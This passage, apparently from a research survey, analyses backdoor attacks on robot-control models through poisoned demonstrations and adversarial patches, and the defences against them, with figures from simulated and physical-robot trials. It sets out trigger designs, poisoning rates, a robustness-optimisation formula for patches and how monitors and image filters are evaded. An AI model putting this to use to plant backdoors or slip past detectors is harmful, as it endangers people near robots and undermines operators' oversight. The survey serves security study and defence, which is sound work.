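With all three attacks, the robot almost always approached the trigger object, so a missed trigger doesn't explain why the older attacks failed. On OpenVLA-OFT and LIBERO-Spatial, GoBA failed most often between lifting and releasing the object. The share of trials still on course dropped by 49.8 percentage points at that step, and only 7.6% ended with the object in place. With BackdoorVLA, the robot released the object in about 60% of trials but placed it properly in only 14.8%, so about three in four releases left the object in the wrong place or unstable. With the new attack, the robot released the object in 90.2% of trials and placed it properly in 86.4%.

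Losses this uneven don't fit the simple calculation in which every stage has the same chance of success. A likely reason is that the trigger is also the object to pick up. The model only has to learn to go to that object to begin the attacker's task, but finishing the task means carrying the object to a plate without being instructed to, and the only examples of this are the later parts of five demonstrations. Inaccurate placement may also explain part of the loss, since a cup left on the rim of the plate would count as a miss.

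An attack that reaches only the first three stages still controls which object the robot picks up. If the object is a knife or a bottle of chemicals, that may be enough to cause harm.

### What the attacker has to control

A patch or object on a tabletop can affect a robot even if no one tampered with its training. A backdoor also requires earlier access to the training data or training process. The table compares what each attack requires.

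| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Control needed during training | Needed when the robot is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The task fails | The training process and the model's weights | The trigger in view |
| DropVLA | The gripper opens | A few demonstrations | The trigger in view at the right moment |
| GoBA | The robot moves the trigger object | Some demonstrations | The object on the table |
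| BackdoorVLA | The robot does another task | Some demonstrations | An object on the table and a phrase in the instruction |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | The robot moves the trigger object | Some demonstrations, the training process and the model's weights | The optimised object on the table |

Zhou and colleagues say that anyone who publishes a dataset or helps to collect its data could carry out their attack. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. BadVLA suits someone who supplies finished models, such as a company that trains them for customers or a person who uploads a doctored version of a public one. The attack by Huang and colleagues needs similar access, so its advantage over GoBA at 1% comes partly from assuming a more powerful attacker. Someone who could only slip five demonstrations into a shared dataset would be limited to the simpler methods in Huang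 and colleagues' comparison.

None of these papers tests how hard it would be to get that access. The researchers poisoned their own copies of the data and did not try to get altered demonstrations past the people who maintain a dataset. They also knew which tasks the model would train on. That knowledge matters especially for GoBA, which at low poisoning rates worked only on tasks with a poisoned demonstration.

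This earlier access gives the attacker some advantages. One poisoned dataset could affect every robot whose model trains on it, and removing the trigger from the table leaves the backdoor in the model. The trigger may not have to be an object. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the starting position of the robot's arm, so there is nothing unusual for the camera or a bystander to see. *FlowHijack*, by An, Luo and colleagues, describes a backdoor designed specifically for flow-matching models such as π0, which use a newer method of generating movements.

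A company can control its training data much better than what people put in front of its robots. Keeping careful records of where each demonstration came from would make a backdoor harder to plant, but it would not protect the robots from a printed patch.

### Filtering, repair and detection

Removing the poisoned demonstrations before training is the earliest way to stop a backdoor. Zhou and colleagues tried to identify them by the final position of the robot's hand. Their filter separated clean and poisoned demonstrations perfectly when the attacker's task ended somewhere unusual, but not when both kinds ended in the same place.

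Compressing, blurring or adding noise to a backdoored model's input images has done little to stop these attacks. *BadVLA*'s attack success score, which also accounts for normal performance, stayed above 94% on average under the strongest compression and noise tested. For the attack by Huang and colleagues, target completion fell from 86.4% to 75.2% with compression and to 72.6% with blurring. Both also reduced the robot's clean success rate by a few points, so part of the drop probably came from a general loss of skill.

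Li and colleagues also tested defences applied to the instruction. When a language model screened instructions for suspicious text, BackdoorVLA's target completion on OpenVLA fell from 75% to 55%. Randomly changing the text had no effect on the attack. Adding a protective sentence to each instruction stopped the attack completely, but the robot also failed all its proper tasks.

More training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *BadVLA* retrained its backdoored models on different LIBERO suites, and the attack still scored 71% to 100% on the new tasks. Huang and colleagues retrained their model for 5,000 steps, which lowered target completion only to 73.4%.

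A preliminary experiment in *TMT* worked much better. It used pairs of scenes with and without the trigger to train a model to act in both as it normally would without the trigger. With the trigger present, success on the proper tasks rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA. But this repair requires scenes that contain the trigger, so a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can only use ordinary retraining.

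Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs and raise an alarm when it looks abnormal. *TMT* is mainly about a detector of this kind. The researchers fitted it on trigger-free runs from three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested it on the other seven, using a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT.

| Backdoor | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% |
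| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% |

GoBA is harder to detect than BadVLA because each of its movements looks normal. Two detectors caught every BadVLA run but only 15% and 18% of GoBA runs, and the second also raised false alarms in half of all normal runs. Unfamiliar tasks make detection harder because they also register as unusual. When the researchers fitted their own detector on normal runs from all ten tasks, it caught 95.4% of GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 0.6% of normal runs.

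These results may be somewhat optimistic. The detector had used a triggered run on a familiar task to select which part of the network to monitor before it was tested on new tasks. No such run would exist for a robot whose backdoor had never been active. At a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, the detector would also interrupt a robot about nine times in every hundred jobs.

The timing of the alarm also matters. With GoBA, the alarm came almost as soon as the trigger appeared, usually early enough to stop the robot before it had moved anything. With DropVLA, it came on average between five and six planning steps after the trigger. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second, so an alarm that late would probably not prevent a drop.

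Stopping a robot mid-attack is risky if it is already holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) therefore tests interrupting a GoBA-backdoored model both when the gripper first touches the trigger object and shortly before the attack is complete. The robot passes only if its hand stays within 3 centimetres of where it was, keeps hold of anything it has grasped, and does not drop or disturb other objects.

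## Why do attacks weaken between the simulator and the physical robot?

One type of patch from Wang and colleagues made every simulated run fail, but only about 43% of trials on a real arm. In the simulator, they pasted the patch directly into the image the model receives. On a real table, someone has to print the pattern and put it in view, a camera has to capture it, and the arm has to carry out the model's commands. The attack can lose some of its effect at each of these steps.

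### From the image file to the model

Simulated tests usually create the attacked image with a simple formula, which Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use in this form:

attacked image = (1 − M) × original image + M × patch

M is 1 for every pixel the patch covers and 0 for the rest, so the patch replaces whatever was there. The arm can't pass in front of the patch and the light in the scene doesn't change its colours, but both can happen to a patch on a real table.

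An attack first weakens when its pattern is printed. The printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and it blurs the sharp edges between pixels. Both errors matter because the attacker has tuned the pattern pixel by pixel. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* used a textured ball to make robots fail, and favoured smooth textures partly so that they would survive printing errors.

Lighting changes the colours again, and shadows or glare can hide part of the pattern. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that the gripper went to their patterned bottle in 79% of runs, but dim light reduced this to 68%. In one of their real-world settings, the gripper went to the attacker's object in 50% to 57% of trials under steady dim or bright light, but in 37% when a screen cast changing light on the scene.

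A flat patch also looks narrower from the side:

visible width = true width × cos(viewing angle)

A flat patch looks half as wide to a camera 60 degrees from head-on, and about a sixth as wide at 80 degrees. Lee and colleagues' flat patch attracted the gripper in 73% of simulated runs when the camera started within 10 degrees of head-on, but in 10.6% when it started at 70 to 90 degrees. Some physical tests largely avoid this loss. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, for instance, fixed the printed patch to a rigid support, roughly facing the camera.

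Distance can weaken a patch attack because the patch's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. Lu and colleagues tested different patch sizes on OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 97% of runs with no patch. A patch covering 5% of the image reduced the success rate to 61.5%, but one covering 3% reduced it only to about 80%. Increasing the distance between camera and patch by less than a third would shrink the patch from 5% to 3% of the image. The attack could weaken even more in practice, since a patch optimised for one size may not work as well at another.

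The arm can cover the patch while reaching for something. When Lee and colleagues hid 40% to 70% of their object on a real table, the gripper went to it in 37% to 43% of trials, compared with 50% to 73% when the object was uncovered.

The camera also changes the image by adjusting exposure and colour balance. Software then shrinks the picture to the size the model accepts, which averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail. Ordinary sensor noise seems to weaken an attack only slightly, since it lowered Lee and colleagues' simulated rate from 79% to 76%. Lu and colleagues also point to motion blur, stronger perspective distortion and clutter in real recordings. Clutter can weaken the patch's effect by adding objects that the attacker may never have seen.

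### Preparing a pattern for many conditions

Attackers can prepare for some of these losses by optimising the pattern over many random versions of the scene. This method, called expectation over transformation, comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues. They introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018. It searches for the pattern p that minimises

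E[ L( f( t(p) ) ) ], with t drawn at random from T

Here t is one random change, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light, and T is the range of changes the attacker expects. The model f receives the changed pattern, and L is a score that falls as the attack gets closer to its aim. E is the average over the changes in T, which the attacker estimates from a sample in each round. The method therefore produces a pattern that works under many conditions but is somewhat weaker under ideal ones.

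The best-known result was a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from most angles. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the turtle as robust to changes in lighting and viewpoint "to reasonable extent".

How much this averaging helps on a physical robot depends on which changes the attacker includes. Wang and colleagues included only rotation and slanting, so their average did not cover dim light or poor ink. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* also varied size, brightness and contrast. Lee and colleagues rendered a solid object from different distances and angles, and varied the lighting before their real-world tests.

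The method can address changes in angle, distance, light and noise if the attacker can simulate them accurately. But no pattern works when the arm covers it completely or the camera points elsewhere. The formula averages over views for one particular model f, so it doesn't prepare the pattern for a different model. It also doesn't account for what the robot's controller does to the commands after the model produces them.

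Even within the chosen range of conditions, an attack optimised for the average is a compromise. Lee and colleagues found that the best texture for a distant camera differed from the best one for a close camera. When they optimised for all distances at once, the gripper went to the bottle in 73.7% of runs, compared with 80.4% for their full method. An attack can also do well on average but hardly work in some conditions, such as when the camera views a flat patch at a steep angle.

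### From the model to the motor

Lu and colleagues suggest that a real robot can partly compensate for wrong decisions through "trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy", but they don't measure either effect. Suppose a controller smooths the arm's motion by averaging the last five sideways commands. A single wrong command of 0.5 among zeros becomes 0.1 for five steps, and commands that alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 also shrink to 0.1 in size. A steady command of 0.5, however, reaches full strength after five steps. Smoothing should therefore do more to weaken attacks that make the arm shake than attacks that keep pushing it one way.

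Mechanical tolerance makes small errors harmless. For example, a gripper with wide fingers can still pick up a cup if the gripper arrives slightly off-centre. This helps the robot complete its intended task despite an attack, but it could also help an attacker who wants the robot to do a different task that requires grasping.

### Three gaps and one misleading label

Papers often treat the move from simulation to reality as a single gap. Their results are easier to interpret if one separates three:

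- **The image gap:** a pattern made with one kind of image, such as computer graphics, has to work on another, such as real camera images.
- **The model gap:** a pattern made with one model has to work on a different model, or on a retrained version of the same one.
- **The closed-loop gap:** changes in single actions have to add up to the intended result over a whole run.

An attacker who prepares a patch in simulation for an unfamiliar robot has to cross all three.

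The closed-loop gap also exists in simulation, where three of the attacks that Ye and colleagues compared failed because of it. On a physical robot, it can make the other losses worse. If the camera is on the robot's wrist, every movement changes the angle and distance of the patch, so if an attack falls short early on, the camera may end up where the patch works even less well. A fixed camera avoids most of this, although the arm can still block its view.

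The label "physical setting" makes it harder to tell which gaps an experiment has crossed. Wang and colleagues used it for patches optimised on real photographs from BridgeData V2, with a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data. They tested these patches by pasting them into LIBERO's simulated images, without using a printer, camera or physical arm. The patches went from real images to simulated ones, the opposite of what an attacker working in a simulator would need. Lu and colleagues adopted the same label. Han and colleagues also report results for "simulated and physical patch settings", separately from their trial with a printed patch on a real arm.

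Lu and colleagues (CVPR 2026) designed a patch to make many different models fail. They optimised it to disturb a surrogate model's internal representation of the image, because they had found that related models represent images in similar ways. The table gives success rates on the assigned task in LIBERO, averaged over the four suites. Lower rates mean a stronger attack.

| Model under attack | No patch | Patch made from simulated images | Patch made from real images |
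|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four versions | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version trained on all suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one version per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The second row contains the paper's headline result. Both 5.75% and 40.25% were measured in the simulator, so the difference between them does not show how much an attack weakens when it moves from a simulator to the real world. The difference also reflects changes in both the images and the surrogate model. The patch from simulated images came from a surrogate already trained on LIBERO, while the patch from real images came from a surrogate trained on real-world data.

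The other rows suggest that the choice of victim model matters a lot. On ordinary OpenVLA, the patch made from real images worked almost as well as the one made from simulated images, but both left task success so close to zero that the test could hardly have shown a difference. On π0, neither patch had much effect, and the one from real images was slightly stronger. Lu and colleagues attribute π0's resistance to its different design, training data and way of producing actions. They don't report results for a harmless patch on π0, so part of the small drop in task success may come from having any unfamiliar pattern in view.

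In their appendix, Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker "physical" attacks to clutter and blur in real scenes, as well as to smoothing and mechanical redundancy. Differences between the images could explain part of the gap in the table. Smoothing and redundancy could explain losses only on a physical robot, not this gap, because the same simulated arm carried out the commands in both cases.

### Attacking the robot's view of its own arm

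If all robot-control models share some skill, an attack on that skill should face a smaller model gap. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that finding the robot's own arm in the camera image is such a skill, since a model has to know where the hand is before it can plan how to reach a cup. They built on Wang and colleagues' observation that some patches had come to look like robot joints. The *VLA-Hijack* patch weakens the model's internal response to the real arm and makes the model respond to the patch as if it were an arm.

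Suppose the hand is 20 centimetres to the left of the cup. If the model mistakes a patch 20 centimetres to the right of the cup for the hand, it will move the hand left, away from the cup. The patch stays where it is, so the model outputs the same movement for the next image, and feedback no longer corrects the error.

Fu and colleagues tested patches on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. They made both kinds of VLA-Hijack patch with OpenVLA, and one of the four OpenVLA versions they tested was the surrogate used to make the patch from simulated images. The table gives average failure rates in LIBERO.

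| Model under attack | No patch | Plain picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack patch from simulated images | VLA-Hijack patch from real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 50.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 10.3% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 10.0% | 21.1% | 17.8% |

The success of this attack depended heavily on the victim model and hardly at all on whether the patch came from simulated or real images. Patches from real images produced an overall failure rate of 63.7%, but OpenVLA failed almost every time, while CronusVLA was only slightly affected. CronusVLA uses several successive frames, which may help it keep track of its real arm, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

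An ordinary picture of an arm nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate, which supports the idea that OpenVLA relies on seeing its arm. The picture had little effect on the other two models, so it is weaker evidence that all models share this reliance.

The comparison with older attacks is less secure, because those attacks may be stronger than Fu and colleagues' rerun of them suggests. Fu and colleagues report average failure rates of 18% to 21% for patches made from real images with Wang and colleagues' objectives. On OpenVLA alone, their rerun of the attack that pushes all three position numbers to their extremes caused failure in about 36% of runs, while Wang and colleagues had reported 100% for that attack with patches made from the same set of photographs. The two groups may have optimised the patches for different lengths of time or put them in different places.

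Joint sensors offer a possible defence, because a patch can't change their readings. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (November 2026) compares where the arm appears in the image with where the joint sensors place it. This defence is mainly for patches that disturb the model's view of the robot, so it may miss an attack that changes which object the robot reaches for.

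### When the simulator gets the physics wrong

The simulator determines whether a task succeeded, so an error in its physics can look like something the robot did. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) gives an example from AI2-THOR, a simulated household. The language model it tests chooses named actions such as "slice" and "break", which is much simpler than controlling an arm's movements. The robot's task was to slice bread, lettuce, a tomato and an egg, while the attacker's text told it to break the egg and a mug.

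In 19 of 20 runs, the robot broke the egg before trying to slice it. In reality, a broken egg can't be sliced, so the robot should have completed at most three-quarters of the task in those runs. But AI2-THOR lets a robot slice a broken egg. In one set of five runs, the average score was 90%, and four runs counted as complete successes. The simulator therefore understated the damage. It also doesn't model fire or injury, so it treats shutting a knife in a microwave only as a series of completed actions.

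The same experiments may overstate how easy the attack would be. Nagaraja and colleagues assumed that the robot would read the attacker's text from a sign in the room, but they gave the text directly to the language model. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real camera and text reader would make mistakes.

Simulators can also turn a success into a failure. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in RoboTwin, the benchmark for two-armed robots, in which the robot correctly puts a can in a basket. The can then shoots out, its speed jumping from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in one simulation step. The physics engine had wrongly detected an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall, and had pushed them apart at once.

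Errors of this type occurred in 40 of the 44 failures by LingBot-VA, a world action model, on five tasks with thin-walled containers. Some of those runs would have failed anyway. Replaying the recorded actions without the violent push raised the success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. In new runs with the collision detection fault corrected, the model succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89.

Dai and colleagues and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* both used RoboTwin to test attacks. This error can affect an unattacked robot but not an attacked one that never gets the can near the basket, so it would lower the clean success rate more than the success rate under attack and make a disruptive attack look slightly weaker than it is. It could also hide successful targeted attacks if the attacker's task ends with an object in a container.

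LIBERO uses a different physics engine, MuJoCo, which removes overlaps more gently. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 different positions, RoboTwin's engine threw it out in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. LIBERO has other faults, such as objects that start partly inside the surface they rest on. *GAUGE* (2026), which compared three other engines with measurements of real objects, found that none was accurate throughout. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape.

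Simulation still has some use despite these faults. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), simulators have predicted real results for short tabletop tasks, but nobody has shown that they do so for long household activities. The tabletop results give some reason to trust simulated tests of whether a robot can move a bowl. They give much less reason to trust simulated tests of a printed patch, because its effect depends on ink, light and the camera.

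### Do targeted attacks lose more?

A weakened patch may still make a robot fail but no longer make it do what the attacker wants. Lee and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of this, because they scored the same attack for both outcomes. In the table, the figures before the arrows all come from simulation under favourable conditions.

| What changed | Gripper goes to the attacker's object | Robot fails its own task |
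|---|---|---|
| Flat patch seen from a steep angle | 73.0% → 10.6% | 77.0% → 44.2% |
| Solid object seen from a steep angle | 78.0% → 34.2% | 79.0% → 56.6% |
| A different image network (Inception-v3) | 79.1% → 56.7% | 81.1% → 70.3% |
| Two cameras instead of one | 79.1% → 63.3% | 81.1% → 78.9% |
| Dim light | 79.1% → 67.8% | 81.1% → 72.2% |

In every row, the attacker's control fell by more than the failure rate did. Many robots that no longer went to the attacker's object still failed to reach their own target. When a flat patch was viewed nearly head-on, only 4% of robots failed without going to the patch, but at the steepest angles about a third did.

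This is good evidence for one simple policy that only reaches for things, but applying it to VLAs and substitute tasks is an inference. The earlier five-stage calculation shows why the difference might be larger there. Suppose every attack's success rate at each stage is a ninth lower on the physical robot. For an attack that must steer the robot through all five stages, a drop from 90% to 80% per stage cuts the completion rate from 59% to 33%. For an attack that only has to break one stage, a drop from 30% to about 27% per stage cuts the failure rate only from 83% to 79%. If the stages succeed or fail together, however, the overall success rate of both attacks falls by the same ninth.

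Making a robot perform a substitute task also depends more on contact than making it fail, because an arm can fail its proper task without touching anything. For a substitute task, the robot has to grasp, carry and release an object, and sudden contact is among the things physics engines simulate worst.

Disruptive attacks aren't always sturdier than targeted ones. Lee and colleagues' purely disruptive pattern caused far fewer failures than their targeted one, which kept itself in view.

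Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that an attack's objective affects how much it weakens, whether or not the attack is targeted. A targeted attack that forced movement along one axis to zero caused failure in 99.5% of simulated runs when its patches were made from simulated images, but 68.7% when they were made from real ones. An untargeted attack that pushed movement along the same axis to its extremes lost only three percentage points. But a cruder untargeted attack on that axis fell from 99.8% to 73.8%, nearly as large a drop as the targeted attack's. All three results are failure rates, so they don't show how much control the targeted attack kept.

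The route of attack probably matters too. Puthumanaillam and colleagues' attack changes a few characters in a typed instruction, so it would avoid the losses caused by printers and cameras. Its success would still depend on the model and on whether the robot could complete the attacker's task in the real world. A backdoor that responds to an ordinary object should also weaken less than a finely tuned pattern, because image models learn to recognise ordinary objects in many kinds of light and from many angles. An optimised patch that has to guide a robot through a whole task is therefore likely to weaken the most, especially if the attacker made it in simulation for a different model.

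## What has been shown on physical robots?

In the trials described here, a real arm moved in front of a real camera, so simulated runs with the label "physical" don't count.

Real arms are much less reliable than simulated ones. Apart from two industrial arms running a small specialised policy, the robots in these studies failed between 28% and 57% of the time without any attack. A failure rate of around 40% under attack is therefore little evidence that the attack worked unless the researchers also measured the same robot's failure rate without it.

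### Making the robot fail

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* provides the clearest evidence of disruption. The researchers prepared a patch using only the opening frames of a run, because a real attacker would rarely see a whole run in advance. They ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm with an overhead camera and tested two tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The robot put a bottle in a pot 36 times without the patch and 6 times with it, and moved a toy tiger from one bowl to another 29 times without it and 4 times with it.

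This attack seems to have worked about as well on the physical robot as in simulation. The robot failed 88% and 92% of attacked trials, compared with about 81% of simulated runs using the same method. The conditions favoured the attack, because the patch was almost as wide as a sheet of office paper and faced a camera above the table. The researchers did not report physical trials with a harmless patch. Han and colleagues measured a 16-point effect from such a patch in simulation, which would explain only part of the 60-point and 50-point increases in the real arm's failure rate.

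*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* tested its textured ball on a two-armed Aloha robot. The researchers optimised the ball's surface in simulation, then printed the ball and put it in the robot's workspace. They tested two models, π0 and RDT (another robot-control model that generates continuous movements), on five tasks, including grabbing a roller and pressing a stapler. The average success rate fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0.

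The paper's text gives much larger effects, with success rates that "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%". These percentages are really transfer rates, meaning the share of the simulated effect that remained on the physical robot. The results for individual tasks confirm this. For example, the ball lowered RDT's success at grabbing the roller by 39 percentage points in simulation and by 32 points on the real robot:

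transfer rate = 32 ÷ 39 ≈ 82%

The actual drops in average success were 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 points for π0, or relative drops of 59% and 53%. The simulated figures used for comparison come from an easy version of the tasks on a clear table. In a harder version with clutter and varied lighting, the models succeeded in simulation only about 2% of the time with the ball present, so the transfer rates apply only to simple scenes.

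The ten transfer rates, covering two models and five tasks, are also surprisingly similar, all between 79% and 84%. Even with 100 trials in every condition, chance alone would typically move each rate by 13 points or more. The researchers treat the narrow range as a sign that the attack is robust, but it is hard to explain without the number of physical trials, which they don't report. They also don't report any trials with a plain ball.

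Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials on a UR10e arm with a fixed webcam, using the type of patch that pushes movements to their extremes. The arm had to grasp, place and manipulate objects. They report an attack success rate of "over 43%", compared with 100% in simulation, but don't report how often the real arm completed the tasks without the patch.

Wang and colleagues call the 43% an increase in the failure rate in their introduction, but an attack success rate in their results section. It is probably the total failure rate. The 100% they give alongside it certainly is a total, because the simulated robot already failed 23.5% of runs without a patch, so its failure rate could not have risen by 100 points. If the real arm failed 30% of its tasks without the patch, the patch added only about 13 points. Wang and colleagues saw the same kind of erratic movement as in simulation, which suggests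 that the patch had some effect, but the 43% doesn't show how much.

Li and colleagues printed a forced-value patch made in simulation and placed it in front of a Franka arm running π0-FAST. The arm failed in 42.5% of trials.

This may be little more than its normal failure rate. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model failed this test without an attack, but their backdoored versions of π0-FAST failed 40% of trials on the same arm with no trigger present. As in simulation, backdoored models are a rough baseline, so the patch could have had a somewhat larger effect than this comparison suggests. The crash into the rubbish bin happened with this patch in view, but a single crash isn't enough to establish that the patch caused it.

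The number of trials is also unclear. Li and colleagues say they conducted all their physical evaluations "over 200 trials", which could mean 200 for each attack or 200 in total. A rate of 42.5% would fit either 85 failures in 200 trials or 17 in 40.

### Stopping the arm, dropping an object and choosing where to reach

In the bread-and-basket trial, Han and colleagues could stop and restart a Franka arm by showing and removing a printed patch. This is a good test because the robot, instruction and scene stay the same, and it rules out a simple breakdown of the arm. They also describe the patch making the arm move forward when it shouldn't.

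But this evidence consists of pictures from one task. Han and colleagues don't report how many times they tried the patch, how often it worked or whether a harmless picture would also have stopped the arm. They also don't say which of their two models controlled the arm, or whether they had access to the model's weights when they made the patch. The trial shows that a printed patch can stop a real arm, but not how reliably.

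Several groups have tried to make a robot drop what it is carrying. Li and colleagues used the DropVLA method to plant this behaviour in π0-FAST. It worked in 20% of physical trials, compared with 94% of simulated trials with a visual trigger. It is unclear what the 20% represents, because the measure is the share of static trials, but the photographs show a moving arm dropping a piece of chicken halfway through the task.

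Some of the loss might come from the sensitivity to trigger position that Xu and colleagues found, because an object on a real table won't appear in exactly the same place in every trial. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, a robotics workshop paper by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), reports a much higher success rate. They tested two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. In one task, the robot sorted screws by colour, and in the other it collected parts from a table and put them on a tray. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training data, and used ordinary workshop objects as triggers.

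Each robot attempted each task ten times with the trigger and ten times without it. With the trigger, the planted behaviour occurred in 8 to 10 of the ten runs for each task on each robot, and in 36 of 40 runs overall. Without it, the robots completed the proper task in 37 of 40 runs.

These numbers are evidence that the attack can control a single movement, not that it can substitute one task for another. The paper describes the planted behaviours as going to an incorrect target and putting an object in the wrong place, but according to the captions under its photographs, the robot dropped a black screw in one task and a reel of solder wire in the other, each time while lifting it. The robot had already found and grasped the object as part of its proper task, so the attack only had to add an unwanted release.

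The policy was also a smaller model than a VLA. It turned camera images into movements and had learned only these jobs, so it had far less to learn than a general-purpose model that follows instructions. This may partly explain why the drop worked 90% of the time here and only 20% on π0-FAST.

The study shows why ordinary safety controls may miss such an attack. An industrial controller can reject or stop a movement that exceeds its limits on speed, force or joint position, but opening the gripper at the wrong moment stays within those limits, as would the movements of most substitute tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a defence that looks for suspicious objects outside the working area and removes them from the image before the policy receives it. In five sorting runs with the trigger present, the robot completed its proper task every time, although the planted behaviour still occurred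 once. When they retrained the policy on clean data instead, the behaviour occurred in three or four of five runs and the robot never completed its task.

The image-cleaning defence hardly slowed production. Using a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 work cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. Using a small onboard computer, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get around the defence by putting the trigger on an object the robot has to handle.

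Lee and colleagues come closer to controlling which object a robot chooses. Their simulated gripper floated freely with no arm attached, so their physical trials also tested whether the attack would work within a real machine's limits on movement. It did, and the gripper went to the attacker's object in up to 73% of trials. But the policy only reached for objects, so the trials don't show that a VLA would pick up the attacker's object and do something with it.

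### Completing the attacker's task

Li et al. and Huang et al. both used backdoors to make real robots complete tasks chosen by the attacker instead of the proper ones. Li et al. trained two backdoored versions of π0-FAST for their Franka arm. When the trigger appeared, one was meant to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin and the other to put it on a plate. On average, the two models completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials with the trigger and the proper task in 60% of trials without it.

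The two models' success rates could differ widely, since rates of 80% and 20% would also average 50%. The paper also leaves unclear how much of the robot's behaviour the attack changed. In the paper's text, the proper task is to put a blue cup on a plate, so the attack has to change at least the object. In the photographs, the unattacked arm puts the chicken in the bin and the attacked arm puts it on the plate. If the measured trials matched the photographs, the attack changed only where the robot put the object.

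Li and colleagues write that their physical results are lower than their simulated ones, but on π0-FAST this is true only of the backdoor that opens the gripper. BackdoorVLA completed its tasks in 50% of physical trials, compared with 48% or 43% in simulation (the paper gives both figures). The physical tasks were probably easier than some of the simulated ones, so this doesn't show that the attack works better on a real arm. But it is evidence that a backdoor can still work with real cameras and real contact with objects.

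Huang and colleagues provide the more detailed evidence. They trained one version of π0.5 to control an AgileX PiPER arm on four tasks, using 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones for each task. The trigger was an extra cup on the table, and the attacker's task was always to put that cup on a white plate. The user's instruction stayed the same.

Each task had 20 trials with the cup and 20 without it. Huang and colleagues counted the attacker's task as complete only if the cup stood stably on the plate and the robot had not grasped any object from its proper task. No trial could therefore count as a success at both tasks, so we can work out how many succeeded at neither.

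| Proper task | Proper task completed, no trigger | Attacker's task completed, trigger present | Proper task completed, trigger present | Neither completed, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Apple in bowl | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Cup in tray | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Apple in bowl, then bowl to tray | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
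| Total | 48 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 26 of 80 |

The robot failed its proper task in 72 of the 80 triggered trials, and in 46 of those failures, nearly two-thirds, it completed the attacker's task instead. This is strong evidence of task substitution because an ordinary malfunction would very rarely put the extra cup on the plate and leave everything else untouched.

With the trigger present, the robot completed the attacker's task about as often as it completed its proper tasks without the trigger. The robot's own limits may therefore explain many of the 26 trials in which it completed neither task. An unpoisoned version of the model completed 50 of 80 proper tasks, so the backdoor did little damage to normal performance. An operator who tested the robot without the trigger would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

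In the bowl-on-plate task, the plate was the destination for both the user's goal and the attacker's, so the attack only had to change which object the robot moved. This doesn't seem to have made the attack easier. The robot completed the attacker's task in 60% of those trials and in 57% of trials on the other three tasks, where the attack also had to change the destination.

The attack's highest success rate, 14 of 20 trials, came when the user's task was longest, but the attacker's task was still only to put one cup on one plate. That was less work than the user had asked for, and with the trigger present, the robot completed it more than twice as often as it normally completed the user's longer task. Like the tests by Li and colleagues, these trials support control over a single pick-and-place task with several stages, but provide no evidence about a longer sequence with several objects.

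The same attack completed its task in about 80% of simulated trials on π0.5, so it was less reliable on the real arm. The failure rate on proper tasks doesn't reveal this drop, because it was 89% in simulation and 90% on the robot. The real robot also failed far more often without an attack, which keeps its failure rate high even if the backdoor has less effect.

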